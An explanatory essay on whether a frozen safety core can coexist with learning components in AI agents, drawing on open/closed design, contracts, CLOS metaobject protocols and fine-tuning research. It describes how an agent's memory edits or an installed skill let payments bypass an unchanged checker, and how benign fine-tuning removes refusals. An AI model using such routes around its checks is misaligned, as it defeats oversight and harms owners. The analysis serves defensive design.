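# Open/closed design for AI systems: can a frozen safety core coexist with components that learn?

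## The open/closed principle and the parts of an AI system

The open/closed principle is the software design rule that programmers should be able to add features to a module (a self-contained piece of a program) without editing it. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer introduced it in his 1988 textbook *Object-Oriented Software Construction*, and it later became one of the five design principles known by the acronym SOLID.

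Engineers who build AI systems face a similar demand. These systems keep changing after release, as developers retrain the models and the agents built on them store memories and acquire tools. Designers usually give some part of the system the job of enforcing safety requirements, for instance by blocking dangerous actions, and they want that part to stay as it was when they tested it. A safety core is a part that has this job and that the rest of the system is not allowed to change. The components around it are learned, meaning that their behaviour comes from training or accumulated experience rather than hand-written rules.

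### Meyer's version and Martin's

The blog post *Choosing the correct openings and closures* reproduces Meyer's original wording. A module is open if it is "still available for extension", so that programmers can add fields to its data structures or give it new operations. It is closed if it is "available for use by other modules", which presupposes a stable, well-defined interface, or description of what the module offers. For a piece of code, closing meant that someone could compile it and put it in a library. For a design document, it meant that management had approved it and the project had published its interface. Meyer thus used "closed" mainly to mean that other people could rely on the module.

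Both properties matter to a project with many modules. Nobody can foresee every feature a module will need, so developers want to keep it open. But if they never close it, everyone whose work depends on it has to wait.

Problems arise when a finished module already has clients, meaning other modules that use it, and a new client needs something slightly different. The developers can edit the module, but the edit may break assumptions that the old clients made, and repairing those clients may affect their own clients in turn. In *Modularity*, a set of lecture slides, Gotshalks (2009) describes the traditional practice as closing a module once it is stable and reopening it when necessary, which means reopening all its clients too. The developers can instead copy the module and edit the copy, which leaves the old clients alone, but after some years of this the organisation has many near-identical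 variants to maintain.

Meyer's solution was inheritance, a feature of object-oriented languages that lets a new class (a template for objects) take everything from an existing class and state only the differences. The old class stays compiled and in use. *Design Principles* (Pop and Sjölund, 2025) quotes Meyer's statement in his book that there is "no need to change the original or to disturb its clients".

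Robert C. Martin, a software consultant, gave the principle its better-known form in a 1996 column for The C++ Report, *The Open-Closed Principle*. He called the source code of a closed module "inviolate" and made the fixed part an abstract interface, a list of operations with no implementation, instead of a finished class. His example is a function that draws a list of shapes. If the function has one branch for circles and another for squares, a programmer who wants to add triangles must edit it, along with every other function that has similar branches. Martin's better version uses an abstract class, Shape, with one operation, Draw. Circles and squares each supply their own Draw, and the function calls Draw on whatever the list contains. A programmer can then add triangles by writing new code, without changing the drawing function. In *The Open Closed Principle*, Martin (2014) took plug-in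 systems such as the Eclipse and Vim editors as the purest case, because the plug-in's code refers to the host program but the host's code never refers to any particular plug-in.

The 1996 column also acknowledges that "no significant program can be 100% closed". For example, the improved drawing function has to change if someone wants all circles drawn before any squares. A designer must therefore guess which kinds of change are likely and close the module against those. Craig Larman, writing in IEEE Software (2001), gave a usable definition in which a module is closed *with respect to X* if changes to X don't affect its clients. In *An Open and Closed Case*, Martin (2013) withdrew his earlier statement that "no one is allowed" to edit a closed module, and restated the aim as being able to change a module's surroundings without changing the module.

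Some programmers think the vocabulary was a mistake from the start. Skeet, in *The Open-Closed Principle, in review*, agrees with the design advice but finds "open", "closed", "extension" and "modification" all unclear. He points out that adding triangles in the shapes example changes the behavior of the drawing function and its collaborators together, not of the function itself. This is a quibble for a drawing program, but it matters more for a safety core, because the people who depend on one are exposed to what the whole combination does.

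### Extension and redefinition

Suppose an online shop has a payment module. When a customer pays, the module first checks the amount and refuses anything over 500 euros. It then passes accepted payments to the code for the chosen payment type, card or voucher.

Extending a module means adding behaviour while preserving all its existing guarantees. For example, a developer can add bank transfers to a payment module by writing a new payment type that fits the existing interface. Cards and vouchers work as before, and payments above 500 euros still fail, including bank transfers, because the limit check runs before the code of any payment type.

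Now a large customer wants to place orders of 5,000 euros. Another developer writes a class that inherits from the payment module, replaces its limit check with one that always passes, and has the shop use the new class instead. The original file is unchanged, and its tests still succeed. But the accounting code, whose author assumed that no payment could exceed 500 euros, now receives one of 5,000. Replacing existing behaviour in this way is called redefinition, and it means that earlier guarantees may no longer hold.

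Neither developer edited the module, so both followed the rule literally. Meyer's own notation for inheritance has a keyword, *redefine*, for what the second developer did. They differ in how they treat the promise about the limit, and the slogan "open for extension, closed for modification" doesn't cover promises. To fill that gap, programmers have used contracts, which explicitly state what a module requires and guarantees. A metaobject protocol, however, makes redefinition even easier, because it is an interface through which a program can inspect and change how its own object system works.

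Where the check is placed also matters. If the shop had left each payment type to apply the limit in its own code, the author of the bank-transfer type could have forgotten it. The change would then have looked like an extension but allowed bank transfers with no limit.

### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools as it goes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and stores its state. The model itself, in the definition that *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses, is a learned function from a context to an output:

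*y* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*)

Here *c* is the context, all the text and other input that the model receives for one call; *y* is the output; and θ is the weights, the numbers that training set. The function only returns an output. The harness turns parts of that output into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, then adds the results to the next context and calls the model again.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) divides the harness into six components: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance. Many safety checks belong in the verification and governance layer. A safety core there is ordinary code, like the rest of the harness, and the same software update can change all of it.

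| Part | What it is | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that determine the model's function | The developer, by further training; anyone with a copy of an openly released model; in some designs the agent, by training on data it has generated |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights, trained while the original weights stay fixed | The developer, or a customer who fine-tunes the model |
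| System prompt | Standing instructions that the harness places in the context | The harness's developer; the operator who deploys the agent; the agent, if the instructions sit in files it can write |
| Memory | Notes and records that persist between sessions | The agent; its owner; indirectly, anyone whose text the agent reads and stores |
| Tools and skills | Programs the agent can call, and written procedures for using them | The developer; the owner; outside authors whose skills the owner installs; in some designs the agent |
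| Harness | The code that runs the loop and connects the other parts | Its developers, through updates; an agent with write access to its own code |
| Monitors | Components that check actions or internal states while the system runs | The operator or the monitor's developer; the agent, if it can write to the monitor's code or settings |

The agent appears in most rows of the last column. An agent that uses its own experience to change its weights, memory, tools, workflow or code is called a self-evolving agent, and researchers now study such agents as a separate field. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts the changing parts into model, context, tools and architecture. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) similarly lists model, memory, tools and workflow, where workflow means the order of the steps and how multiple agents cooperate.

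OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer, shows how several parties can change an agent. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), it has full access to the machine and connects to services such as email and financial platforms. Its long-term memory, identity and behaviour settings, and skills are all stored in files that enter the model's context at every session. The agent rewrites these files as it learns, and the owner can edit them or install new skills from outside. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports marketplaces with more than a million skills for agents of this type, some of which bring third-party programs with them. A stranger who publishes a popular skill can therefore change what thousands of agents can do.

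The parts also change at different speeds. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of coding agents, observes that the harness and the model develop largely independently and that harness code changes much faster than developers retrain models. A combination of harness and model that has passed a safety test may therefore soon be out of use.

Designers can limit what the agent itself may change. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a loaded skill stay fixed for the whole session. If the agent tries to edit it, a human operator must approve or refuse, and a log records the decision along with digital fingerprints of the skill before and after. An approved edit produces a new skill, which must be verified before the next session. Without this rule, an agent could rewrite a verified skill after loading it, and the unchecked text would still be labeled "verified".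 *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in which agents may write code that reshapes their working environment, while a harness designed by humans controls which of that code runs, persists and gets reused.

### Three senses of closed

People who call part of an AI system "frozen" or "locked" may mean any of three things. A part is closed in text if its code or weights do not change. It is closed in behaviour if what it does stays the same. It is closed in authority if nothing else in the system can override or avoid its decisions.

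The first does not guarantee the other two. Suppose a company has an agent that pays invoices, and a short program that approves or rejects each payment. The program's file is read-only, and an auditor confirms every night that it has not changed. The program approves a payment only if the recipient is on the list of approved suppliers. The agent keeps that list in its memory, because registering new suppliers is part of its work.

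Suppose a checker rejects a payment to an unknown firm on Monday. On Tuesday the agent reads a plausible email from that firm and adds it to the checker's list of known firms, so the checker approves the same payment on Wednesday. On Thursday the owner installs an accounting skill that has its own bank login, and payments made through the skill no longer reach the checker. The auditor finds nothing wrong all week. The checker's text stayed closed to modification, but its decision changed and the agent gained a way to bypass it.

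The company cares about which payments leave its account, so for a safety core, closed in behaviour has to mean that the verdict on a given action stays the same even when other parts of the system alter what the core reads. The checker failed this test even though it never changed as a mathematical function, since the same payment and the same list would always have produced the same verdict. A language model with frozen weights is fixed in the same sense, because *f*<sub>θ</sub> stays the same function while the harness feeds it a different *c*. Yet *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* notes that a harness update can "fundamentally alter agent behavior" with the model unchanged. In Larman's terms, the checker was closed with respect to edits of its own file but not with respect to the supplier list.

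A component can also be closed in one sense and open in another. A programmer can rewrite the checker in a faster language without changing any of its verdicts, so its text changes but its behaviour stays closed. If the company revises the checker's rule every month but keeps the checker as the only route to the bank, only its authority is closed. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for a trusted layer between agents and their resources, explains that closed authority requires the agent to have no other access to the same models, tools or data stores, whether through leftover credentials or a direct path to a file. It matters less whether the layer runs inside the agent's program or as a separate gateway.

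All three senses are relevant to *Ouroboros* (2026), a coding agent that develops its own code. Its "constitution", a document of principles that is always in its context, provides closure in text through a protected core of five principles that the agent cannot delete or demote. The document also demands closure in authority by requiring that the operator's emergency stop always be able to halt every process at once, and that no code, prompt or argument from the agent delay it. Closure in behaviour is less settled. One of the five principles requires several models to review every self-modification, but the wider review of the whole code repository runs only in a mode that the owner selects. The agent skips it in the low mode, so the amount of checking can vary while the protected text stays the same.

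Freezing a safety core's files is easy, but it is harder to determine whether its behaviour and authority can also stay fixed while the weights, memory, tools and code around it keep changing.

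## Overriding, contracts and metaobject protocols

In an object-oriented program, a method (an operation that belongs to a class) can behave differently even though nobody has edited its code. This is because methods call each other by name, and the program chooses which version to run only when the call happens. A subclass, which is a class that inherits from another, can override an inherited method by supplying its own version. For objects of the subclass, all inherited code that calls the method by name then runs the new version.

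### How untouched code changes its result

Java's standard library has a class called HashSet, which stores a collection without duplicates. Its method add inserts one element, and its method addAll inserts every element of a list. The library's author, Joshua Bloch (2022), in *You should favor composition over inheritance in Java. Here’s why*, imagines a programmer who wants to count how many insertions a program has attempted. She writes a subclass with a counter and overrides both methods, so that add raises the counter by one and addAll raises it by the length of the list. Each then calls the inherited version to do the actual work. When the program calls addAll with a list of three words, the following happens:

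1. The subclass's addAll raises the counter by three and calls HashSet's addAll.
2. HashSet's addAll goes through the list and calls add for each word.
3. The object belongs to the subclass, so each of these calls runs the subclass's add, which raises the counter by one and inserts the word.

The counter ends at six. The set holds the right three words, and HashSet is exactly as its developers released it.

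Now suppose that the programmer overrides only add, so that it silently drops any word longer than ten letters. The unchanged addAll then drops long words too, although its documentation says that it adds every element it receives. San José State University's *The Liskov Substitution Principle (LSP)* gives a similar example. A bag can hold the same number several times, and a function written for bags adds the number 10 twice. Its stated result is that the bag contains two more tens than before. A programmer then derives a set from the bag by overriding add so that it ignores numbers already present. When the function receives such a set, the count of tens rises by one at most.

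Sometimes a programmer wants this effect. If her version of add refuses forbidden elements, addAll automatically refuses them too. But that protection depends on addAll calling add, and the HashSet documentation doesn't mention that it does.

### The fragile base class problem

Bloch's programmer could repair her counter by deleting her version of `addAll`. The inherited version would call her `add` three times, so the counter would show three. If a later release of Java made `addAll` store elements directly, the counter would show zero, again without any change to her code.

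Mikhajlov and Sekerinski (1998) analysed this kind of failure in *A Study of the Fragile Base Class Problem*. It occurs in open systems, where the developers of a base class (the class that others inherit from) do not know what extensions their users have written. A revision that looks acceptable to the developers can damage those extensions, even if it keeps every promise made to ordinary clients, because subclasses also depend on which methods of the base class call which others.

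Overriding can cause worse failures than a wrong count. Suppose a subclass overrides add to call addAll with a one-element list, so that all insertions go through one place. This works while addAll stores elements directly. If a new release of the superclass makes addAll call add, the two methods call each other until the program crashes. Ruby and Leavens, in *Safely Creating Correct Subclasses without Seeing Superclass Code*, list both non-termination and unexpected behaviour as results of inherited code calling methods that a subclass has overridden.

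Bloch's most serious case concerns security. A program relies on every element of a collection having passed some test, so a subclass overrides each insertion method to run the test first. The next release of the base class adds a new insertion method, which the subclass inherits without the test, and anyone can use it to insert an illegal element. Bloch reports that several security holes of this kind appeared when Java's old Hashtable and Vector classes joined its newer collections framework. The test was closed in the sense that its code was unchanged, and it would still have classified every element correctly, but the new method bypassed it.

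A system needs the property that Mikhajlov and Sekerinski called flexibility, which means that developers can safely replace a base class with its revision when extensions exist. They gave five examples that violate flexibility in different ways, then proved that certain restrictions on inheritance guarantee it. Their earlier paper, *The Fragile Base Class Problem and Its Impact on Component Systems* (1997), had presented these restrictions as five requirements, with checklists for designers and developers of component frameworks. The theorem covers only programs that follow the restrictions, so someone still has to check that they do.

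### Contracts and behavioural subtypes

Meyer's contracts can be used to decide which overrides are acceptable. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) explains the idea with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. If the client does so, the courier must deliver the package within four hours. In software, the caller's duties are preconditions, which must hold when the call begins, and the routine's duties are postconditions, which must hold when it ends. Meyer gives the example of a routine that attaches a new child to a node in a tree. Its precondition is that the child exists, and its postcondition is that the node has exactly one more child than before and is the new child's parent. A broken precondition means a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition means a bug in the routine.

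Overriding then works like subcontracting. If the courier passes the package to a colleague, the client is still owed what the contract says. The colleague may accept packages of 8 kilograms or deliver in two hours, but may not turn away one of 4 kilograms or take six hours. Lecture notes from Aalborg University give the corresponding rule for software: an overriding method may keep or weaken the original precondition, and may keep or strengthen the original postcondition. In symbols, where ⇒ means "implies":

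*pre*<sub>old</sub> ⇒ *pre*<sub>new</sub>

*post*<sub>new</sub> ⇒ *post*<sub>old</sub>

The version of add that drops long words breaks the second line, because the original postcondition requires the element to be in the collection afterwards. If every override of add kept that postcondition, addAll could rely on it, and nobody would have to inspect the subclasses to know that addAll works. The miscounting subclass, by contrast, satisfies HashSet's whole contract. Only its own count is wrong, because the contract doesn't specify which methods call each other.

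Under this rule, a safety requirement should be written as a guarantee, not as a demand on callers. If the payment module's limit of 500 euros is a precondition, callers must not submit more than that. But a subclass that accepts 5,000 only weakens the precondition, which the rule allows. If the limit is instead a postcondition that no payment above 500 euros leaves the module, the same subclass breaks it.

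Meyer's views on checking support the same conclusion. He rejected defensive programming, the habit of retesting everything inside each routine, because redundant tests add complexity, which causes bugs. His absolute rule was that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in a test in the routine's body, never both. When a caller breaks a precondition, the routine is "not bound to do anything". This division of labour makes sense among programmers who cooperate, but a safety core exists partly because its callers may misbehave, and a precondition would make those same callers responsible for keeping the limit.

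Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, started from what a program can rely on and worked back to the rules. They pointed out that stacks and queues can both have a method put and a method get with the same kinds of input and output. A compiler would accept either in place of the other, yet a program written for a stack, which returns the newest element first, will probably fail with a queue, which returns the oldest. Their Subtype Requirement is stronger:

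If *S* is a subtype of *T*, then every property provable for all objects of *T* must also hold for all objects of *S*.

They meant safety properties in the technical sense, which require that nothing bad happens. Some are invariants, which hold in every state of an object. For example, a bag never holds more elements than its bound allows. Others are history properties, which relate an earlier state to a later one. For example, the bag's bound never changes.

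History properties matter because a subclass can do harm without overriding anything. Liskov and Wing consider two users who share an object. One believes it is a bag, while the other knows it is a stack and also uses the stack's additional methods, whose effects the first user sees. Their example of a harmless addition is swap_top, which replaces the top element of a stack. Anyone could get the same effect by removing the top element and pushing a new one, so a user of bags could already have seen it. A method that enlarged the bound would not be harmless. By the same reasoning, if the payment module's limit was supposed to stay constant, a subclass that adds a method for raising it is not a proper subtype, even if it leaves every inherited method alone.

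Liskov and Wing gave two ways to prove that a subtype is sound. The specification can list the history properties as an explicit constraint, which the subtype's own constraint must imply. Or the programmer can explain each extra method as a sequence of calls to the supertype's methods, as with swap_top. Either way, a person proves a few lemmas from the two specifications. A compiler that checks only input and output types does not prove them. Meyer's language, Eiffel, can test assertions at run time if the programmer turns that on. But the fault is hard to locate when the mistake is in how classes inherit from each other, and *Behavioral Contracts and Behavioral Subtyping* reports that no contract-monitoring tool then in existence assigned blame correctly in such cases.

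### Final classes and wrappers

A language can also let programmers forbid overriding altogether, as Java does with the keyword `final` and C# with `sealed`. Subclasses cannot replace a method marked with the keyword, and a class marked with it cannot have subclasses. Northeastern University's *The Perils of Inheritance* advises programmers to make a class final unless they are designing and documenting it for extension.

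Sealing a method does not fully protect its behaviour if it calls other methods that subclasses can override. For example, a final addAll that calls an overridable add will behave differently when a subclass overrides add. The Northeastern notes avoid this by moving the code that add and addAll share into a private method, which subclasses cannot override. Likewise, if a safety core contains a sealed check, everything that check calls must also be protected from overriding.

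Bloch prefers composition. The new class holds an object of the old class in a private field and passes calls on to it, adding its own behaviour. A counter built this way shows three, because HashSet's addAll calls HashSet's own add, not the wrapper's. New methods in HashSet don't matter either, since callers can't reach them through the wrapper. The design does depend on everyone using the wrapper. Bloch mentions that this can fail, for example, when the wrapped object passes a reference to itself to another object, which then calls it directly.

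### A language that programs can change

All of these remedies assume that the language's own rules are fixed, so that assigning a value to a field stores the value and a method call runs the method the manual specifies. A metaobject protocol lets a program change these rules.

The best-known metaobject protocol belongs to the Common Lisp Object System (CLOS), the object-oriented part of the language Common Lisp. Gregor Kiczales, Jim des Rivières and Daniel Bobrow set it out in their 1991 book *The Art of the Metaobject Protocol*. LispWorks' *Concepts*, a version of the specification, calls the protocol "a description of CLOS itself as an extensible CLOS program". Each class, method and field definition in a program is itself an object, called a metaobject, which the program can inspect and pass around. Like any other object, a metaobject belongs to a class, and the methods of that class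 determine how it behaves.

Reading a field shows how this works. CLOS calls fields slots, and a program reads one with the function slot-value. That function looks up the metaobject describing the slot, then calls slot-value-using-class, which takes the object's class as an additional input and does the actual reading. slot-value-using-class is a generic function, meaning it has several methods and CLOS chooses among them by the classes of the inputs. Ordinary classes are themselves objects of a class called standard-class, so the method for standard-class normally runs. A class whose objects are classes, such as standard-class, is called a metaclass. A programmer can define a subclass of standard-class, write a new reading method for it, and make selected classes instances of that subclass. CLOS then uses the new method to read slots in objects of those classes.

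Calls to generic functions are open in a similar way. *Metaobject Protocols* (Kiczales, Ashley and colleagues, 1993) breaks a call into four steps. CLOS (1) determines the class of each required input, (2) uses those classes to find and sort the applicable methods, (3) combines these into one, called the effective method, and (4) runs that method on the inputs. The second and third steps are themselves calls to generic functions, so a program can change which methods apply and how CLOS combines them.

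### Disabling a check without editing it

Suppose a bank's program has an `account` class with a `blocked` slot. When the fraud department reports a problem, the function `block-account` sets this slot to true. The function `pay` reads the slot before every payment and stops if it is true. Both functions are short, correct and well tested.

Another developer notices that the program spends much of its time writing account data to disk. She defines a new metaclass whose slot writes go into a queue, which the program stores every night. In the simplified protocol that Kiczales and colleagues use for teaching, where set-value is the function that writes a slot, her code is only a few lines:

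```
(defclass batching-class (standard-class) ())

(defmethod set-value ((c batching-class) object slot-name new-value)
  (push (list object slot-name new-value) *pending-writes*))
```

She adds the option *:metaclass batching-class* to the definition of account. At ten in the morning the fraud department blocks an account. The function block-account runs without an error, and the slot's new value goes into the queue. At five past ten a payment arrives. The function pay reads the slot, which still contains false, and sends the money.

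The change altered what "set this slot" means, without editing or overriding block-account or pay. An auditor who compared the files for those two functions with last week's would find no difference, and a test of pay on an account whose slot really contains true would succeed.

Method combination can produce the same result. CLOS lets a programmer attach a before-method to a generic function, which runs ahead of the main method and can stop the call by raising an error, so it is a natural place for a check. But if someone gives `pay` a new class of generic function whose combination step assembles only the main methods, the check never runs, even though it is still in the source file and the system still lists it among `pay`'s methods.

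### The case for opening the language

Kiczales and colleagues began with complaints from users. CLOS was supposed to be small and powerful, but its users also wanted compatibility with older languages, better performance and room for experiments. No fixed design could satisfy all these demands.

The performance problem arises because a language's implementers make decisions for all its users. The 1993 paper compares a position class, with two slots that every object uses, and a person class from a knowledge base, with a thousand slots, only a few of which any one object uses. An array, which reserves a place for every slot, is best for positions. For people it wastes nearly all its space, and a hash table that stores only the slots in use is better. An implementer has to choose one, and will usually choose the array. A metaobject protocol lets the programmer who writes the person class reverse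 that choice for that class alone, by replacing the three functions that create objects, read slots and write slots, without changing the program that uses the class.

Other users wanted to change what programs mean. Flavors and Loops were older object systems for Lisp, and code written for them was mostly easy to convert to CLOS. But the systems have different rules for which parent class takes priority when a class inherits from several, so a converted program could inherit the wrong method. A metaobject protocol lets the programmer change the priority rule instead of rewriting the code or reimplementing Flavors. The base language can then stay small, because it doesn't have to include features that few people need.

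Opening the language also risked making it slow. Reading a slot should take two memory accesses, and calling a generic function at every read would be far too slow. For method calls, the designers stored the result of the lookup and reused it. To make this possible, they had to require that a customised lookup always return the same result for the same inputs.

Foote (1992) defended opening languages on broader grounds. *Objects, Reflection, and Open Languages* compares designers who keep programmers from changing the language to the Hamiltonians of early American politics, who did not trust the masses to choose a president. In his view, such designers leave everyone stuck with their mistakes for a generation, as Pascal's designers did with its inflexible arrays. He conceded that an open language lets a clumsy programmer harm his own work several times a second, but he called the argument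 from danger "a red herring" because competent programmers would use the power with care. That may be right for people working on their own programs, but it is much less convincing where strangers can add code or where the programmer is an AI agent that can edit its own improvement procedure.

### What programs may not redefine

*The Art of the Metaobject Protocol* includes a specification that limits what portable programs may do, meaning programs that should run on any implementation of CLOS. GNU's *Overview* reproduces this specification with notes on one implementation, CLISP. The rules distinguish between extending a method and overriding it. Suppose a program adds a method that runs before an existing one, and the existing one runs only if the new method invokes it with the instruction call-next-method. The new method *extends* the existing one if it invokes it and *overrides* it if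 it doesn't. The definition applies to a given set of inputs, so the same method may extend the original for small payments and override it for large ones.

| What a portable program wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Redefine a class, generic function, method or method combination from the specification | Forbidden |
| Add a method to a generic function from the specification | Allowed if the method applies only to inputs that involve a class of the program's own |
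| Extend a method from the specification | Allowed unless the method's description prohibits it; the new method must normally return the value that the original returned |
| Override a method from the specification | Forbidden unless the method's description explicitly allows it; related methods usually need overriding too |
| Redefine one of its own metaobject classes | Forbidden; methods for such a class must normally exist before its first object |

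Requiring developers to involve a class of their own keeps their changes local. The bank's developer could change how accounts store their slots, but not how all objects do, because that would mean replacing the method for standard-class. Other people's libraries loaded into the same program therefore keep working as before. The rules also apply to CLOS implementers. They may rearrange its internal classes, but for every user-defined class, methods with the same behaviour must apply in the same order as they would have without the rearrangement.

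The 1993 paper calls the same aim locality and distinguishes several forms of it. A programmer should be able to change one feature, such as slot inheritance, without taking over others, such as method inheritance. She should be able to mark in her program exactly where the new behaviour applies and restrict it to particular objects. She should also be able to change one part of the implementation's strategy, such as how objects are stored, without affecting another, such as how methods are found. A small change should take little code. Kiczales and colleagues offer these as early design principles that are "neither sharp nor orthogonal".

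They tried them out on Ploy, a Scheme interpreter whose protocol has only nine generic functions. One extension prints a message whenever a program reads or sets a chosen variable. If the programmer marks *x* this way, the neighbouring variable *y* behaves as before. The code consists of before-methods, so the ordinary reading and writing still take place. Other extensions change the order in which Scheme evaluates expressions or how long variables stay visible. Each extension took between 8 and 30 lines, and a program could use all of them at once.

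In this form, a metaobject protocol applies open/closed design to the language itself. Meyer's module was closed because clients could rely on it, and open because a subclass could add to it. Likewise, the language's standard classes and functions are closed, and programs customise it through subclasses. The protocol also has a contract. LispWorks states that all methods on a generic function in the protocol must behave consistently with that function's description. A hash-table representation for person meets this contract because a read returns whatever the program last wrote, but the bank's queue breaks it. The two developers of the payment module differed in the same way, since one kept the promise about the limit and the other replaced it.

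Foote's terms for languages fit this contrast. He calls a language *extensible* if programs can add features but not redefine old ones, and *mutable* if they can redefine existing parts of the system while it runs. His experimental language Ego was mutable, at least for its data, because programs could freely inspect and modify all the structures that the interpreter used. A program in a mutable language has no standard part that others can rely on, so the open/closed principle has nothing to apply to. Reflection, a program's ability to examine and change itself, has a weaker form called introspection, which raises none of these problems because a program can examine the objects that implement it but cannot alter them.

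The contrast is weaker in practice than on paper, because most of the restrictions rely on voluntary compliance. If a program breaks one, the results are undefined under the specification, so the program may crash or it may work. Some limits do have technical backing. Lisp Docs, an online edition of the documentation, notes that CLOS signals an error when a program tries to create or reinitialise one of the built-in classes, and CLISP warns that redefining a metaobject class has no effect. CLOS relies on programmers to observe the other restrictions because they want their code to keep running on the next implementation.

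Even the rule about extending methods does not guarantee good behaviour. A method can invoke the original write, change the slot again, and then return the original's value as required. By the book's definition it has extended the original, but the slot contains the wrong value. It is easy to see whether a method invokes the original, but whether it is consistent with a description in English is a matter of judgement. In a note to the specification, the designers admit that they found it hard to make clear what extensions users can and cannot write. They call this "specifying leeway", which "seems difficult using current technology".

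The rules also fall short for a safety core because they protect the standard language and other people's classes from a program's changes, but not the program's own checks. The class account belonged to the bank, so the bank's developer was entitled to change its metaclass, and a more careful version of her code could have been fully portable and still affected pay. To keep a check's behaviour closed, its designers must close its own text, the classes of the data it reads, and the rules by which those classes work.

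### The tower of interpreters

If a program can change the rules that run it, can it also change whatever runs those rules? Brian Cantwell Smith explored this question at MIT in the early 1980s with a language called 3-Lisp.

An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its steps. In 3-Lisp, the interpreter of a user's program is also written in 3-Lisp, so it needs its own 3-Lisp interpreter, and so on, forming an endless tower. A user's program moves up the tower by calling a reflective procedure, whose body runs one level higher, as though it were part of the interpreter. The procedure receives as ordinary data the expression that the program was evaluating, the table of current variable values, and a representation of everything the program was going to do next. It can examine and change these, then let the program continue or send it somewhere else.

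A reflective procedure can defeat any check at the user's level. If `pay` calls one before comparing an amount with a limit, that procedure can change the limit in the table of values. It can also replace the rest of the computation, including the comparison. Putting the check in the interpreter one level up doesn't help, because a second reflective step reaches that level too.

3-Lisp can run on a real computer without building its infinite tower, because a program has reached only a finite number of levels at any moment. All the levels above those behave in the same standard way, so one built-in interpreter, written outside 3-Lisp, can stand in for them. When the program reflects to a new level, the implementation constructs the data for that level. Every level is open to change from inside the tower, but the built-in interpreter and the machine it runs on are not part of the tower.

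Other open systems end the regress differently. Henry Lieberman worked on languages in which methods are objects, and Foote quotes him on why an object that represents a method cannot have methods of its own: "otherwise infinite recursion would result". Smalltalk's designers tried to let curious users examine and alter as much as possible, but one of them, Daniel Ingalls, acknowledged a kernel of code that normal users could not reach, and aimed to keep it small. In CLOS, standard-class is an instance of itself, so the chain of metaclasses ends in a loop. Method lookup is circular too. If finding the methods for a call requires calling a generic function, that second call needs a lookup of its own, so every implementation needs some built-in lookup that skips the protocol. The Scheme systems of Kiczales and colleagues have no tower, because the changeable level is written in CLOS, a different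 language from the programs it runs.

Gabriel (2010), in *A Review of The Art of the Metaobject Protocol*, explains that when a program modifies the same CLOS it is running on, a large enough change may stop CLOS working or leave the programmer unable to understand what it is doing. Gabriel was part of the group that designed CLOS, and he says this is partly why they never standardised the protocol. It was difficult to work out what programs could be allowed to change and what had to be restricted "to maintain a consistent base".

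Every running system has a fixed base that carries out instructions, including those that disable a check. It was not built to enforce rules about payments. The bank's check was ordinary code, and the developer could change the rules for how the machine ran it. To protect the check, the bank would have to move it into the part of the system that programs cannot reach, or close every changeable level it depends on.

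## Freezing safety-related layers inside a neural network

A language model refuses to help with fraud because its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. The effect of that training lies somewhere among the billions of weights that the model also uses for other tasks, such as summarising a letter, and not in a separate module. If the weights behind refusal were all in one part of the network, a developer could freeze that part as a safety core and let the rest keep learning.

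### Fine-tuning, gradient masking and adapters

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's customer letters. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the loss *L*, a number that is high when the model gives the desired answers a low probability. It also computes the gradient ∇*L*, which states how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased. It then moves every weight a small step the other way:

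θ ← θ − η ∇*L*(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The loss covers only the examples in the batch, so if none of them contains a harmful request, it does not rise when the model stops refusing such requests.

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32. Each layer contains several matrices of weights and passes its result, a list of numbers known as the hidden state, to the layer above. Developers can freeze some of the weights by gradient masking. They multiply the gradient, entry by entry, by a mask *m* that is 0 for frozen weights and 1 for the others:

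θ ← θ − η *m* ⊙ ∇*L*(θ)

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves all the original weights unchanged. Where the model used a matrix *W*, it now uses *W* + *BA*, and training changes only the two thin matrices *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds 131,072. The file that contains *W* stays the same, but the model computes with the sum, so its behaviour can change as if someone had edited *W*. Similarly, a subclass can override a method without editing the original class's code. Freezing a layer's weights therefore protects its behaviour only if nobody can attach an adapter to it either.

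### How ordinary training removes refusals

Developers may want to freeze safety-related layers because training on harmless data can make a model less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of the model, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The model's attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests it complied with, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This rate usually rises as the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests the model declines, falls.

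Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the damage. Guo and colleagues prepared two more versions of the model, one trained on 256 additional safety examples and the other on about 10,000. Neither complied with any harmful request at the start. The table gives attack success rates in percent after training on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either with all weights trainable or through an adapter.

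| Starting model | Before | All weights, 100 | All weights, 5,000 | Adapter, 100 | Adapter, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

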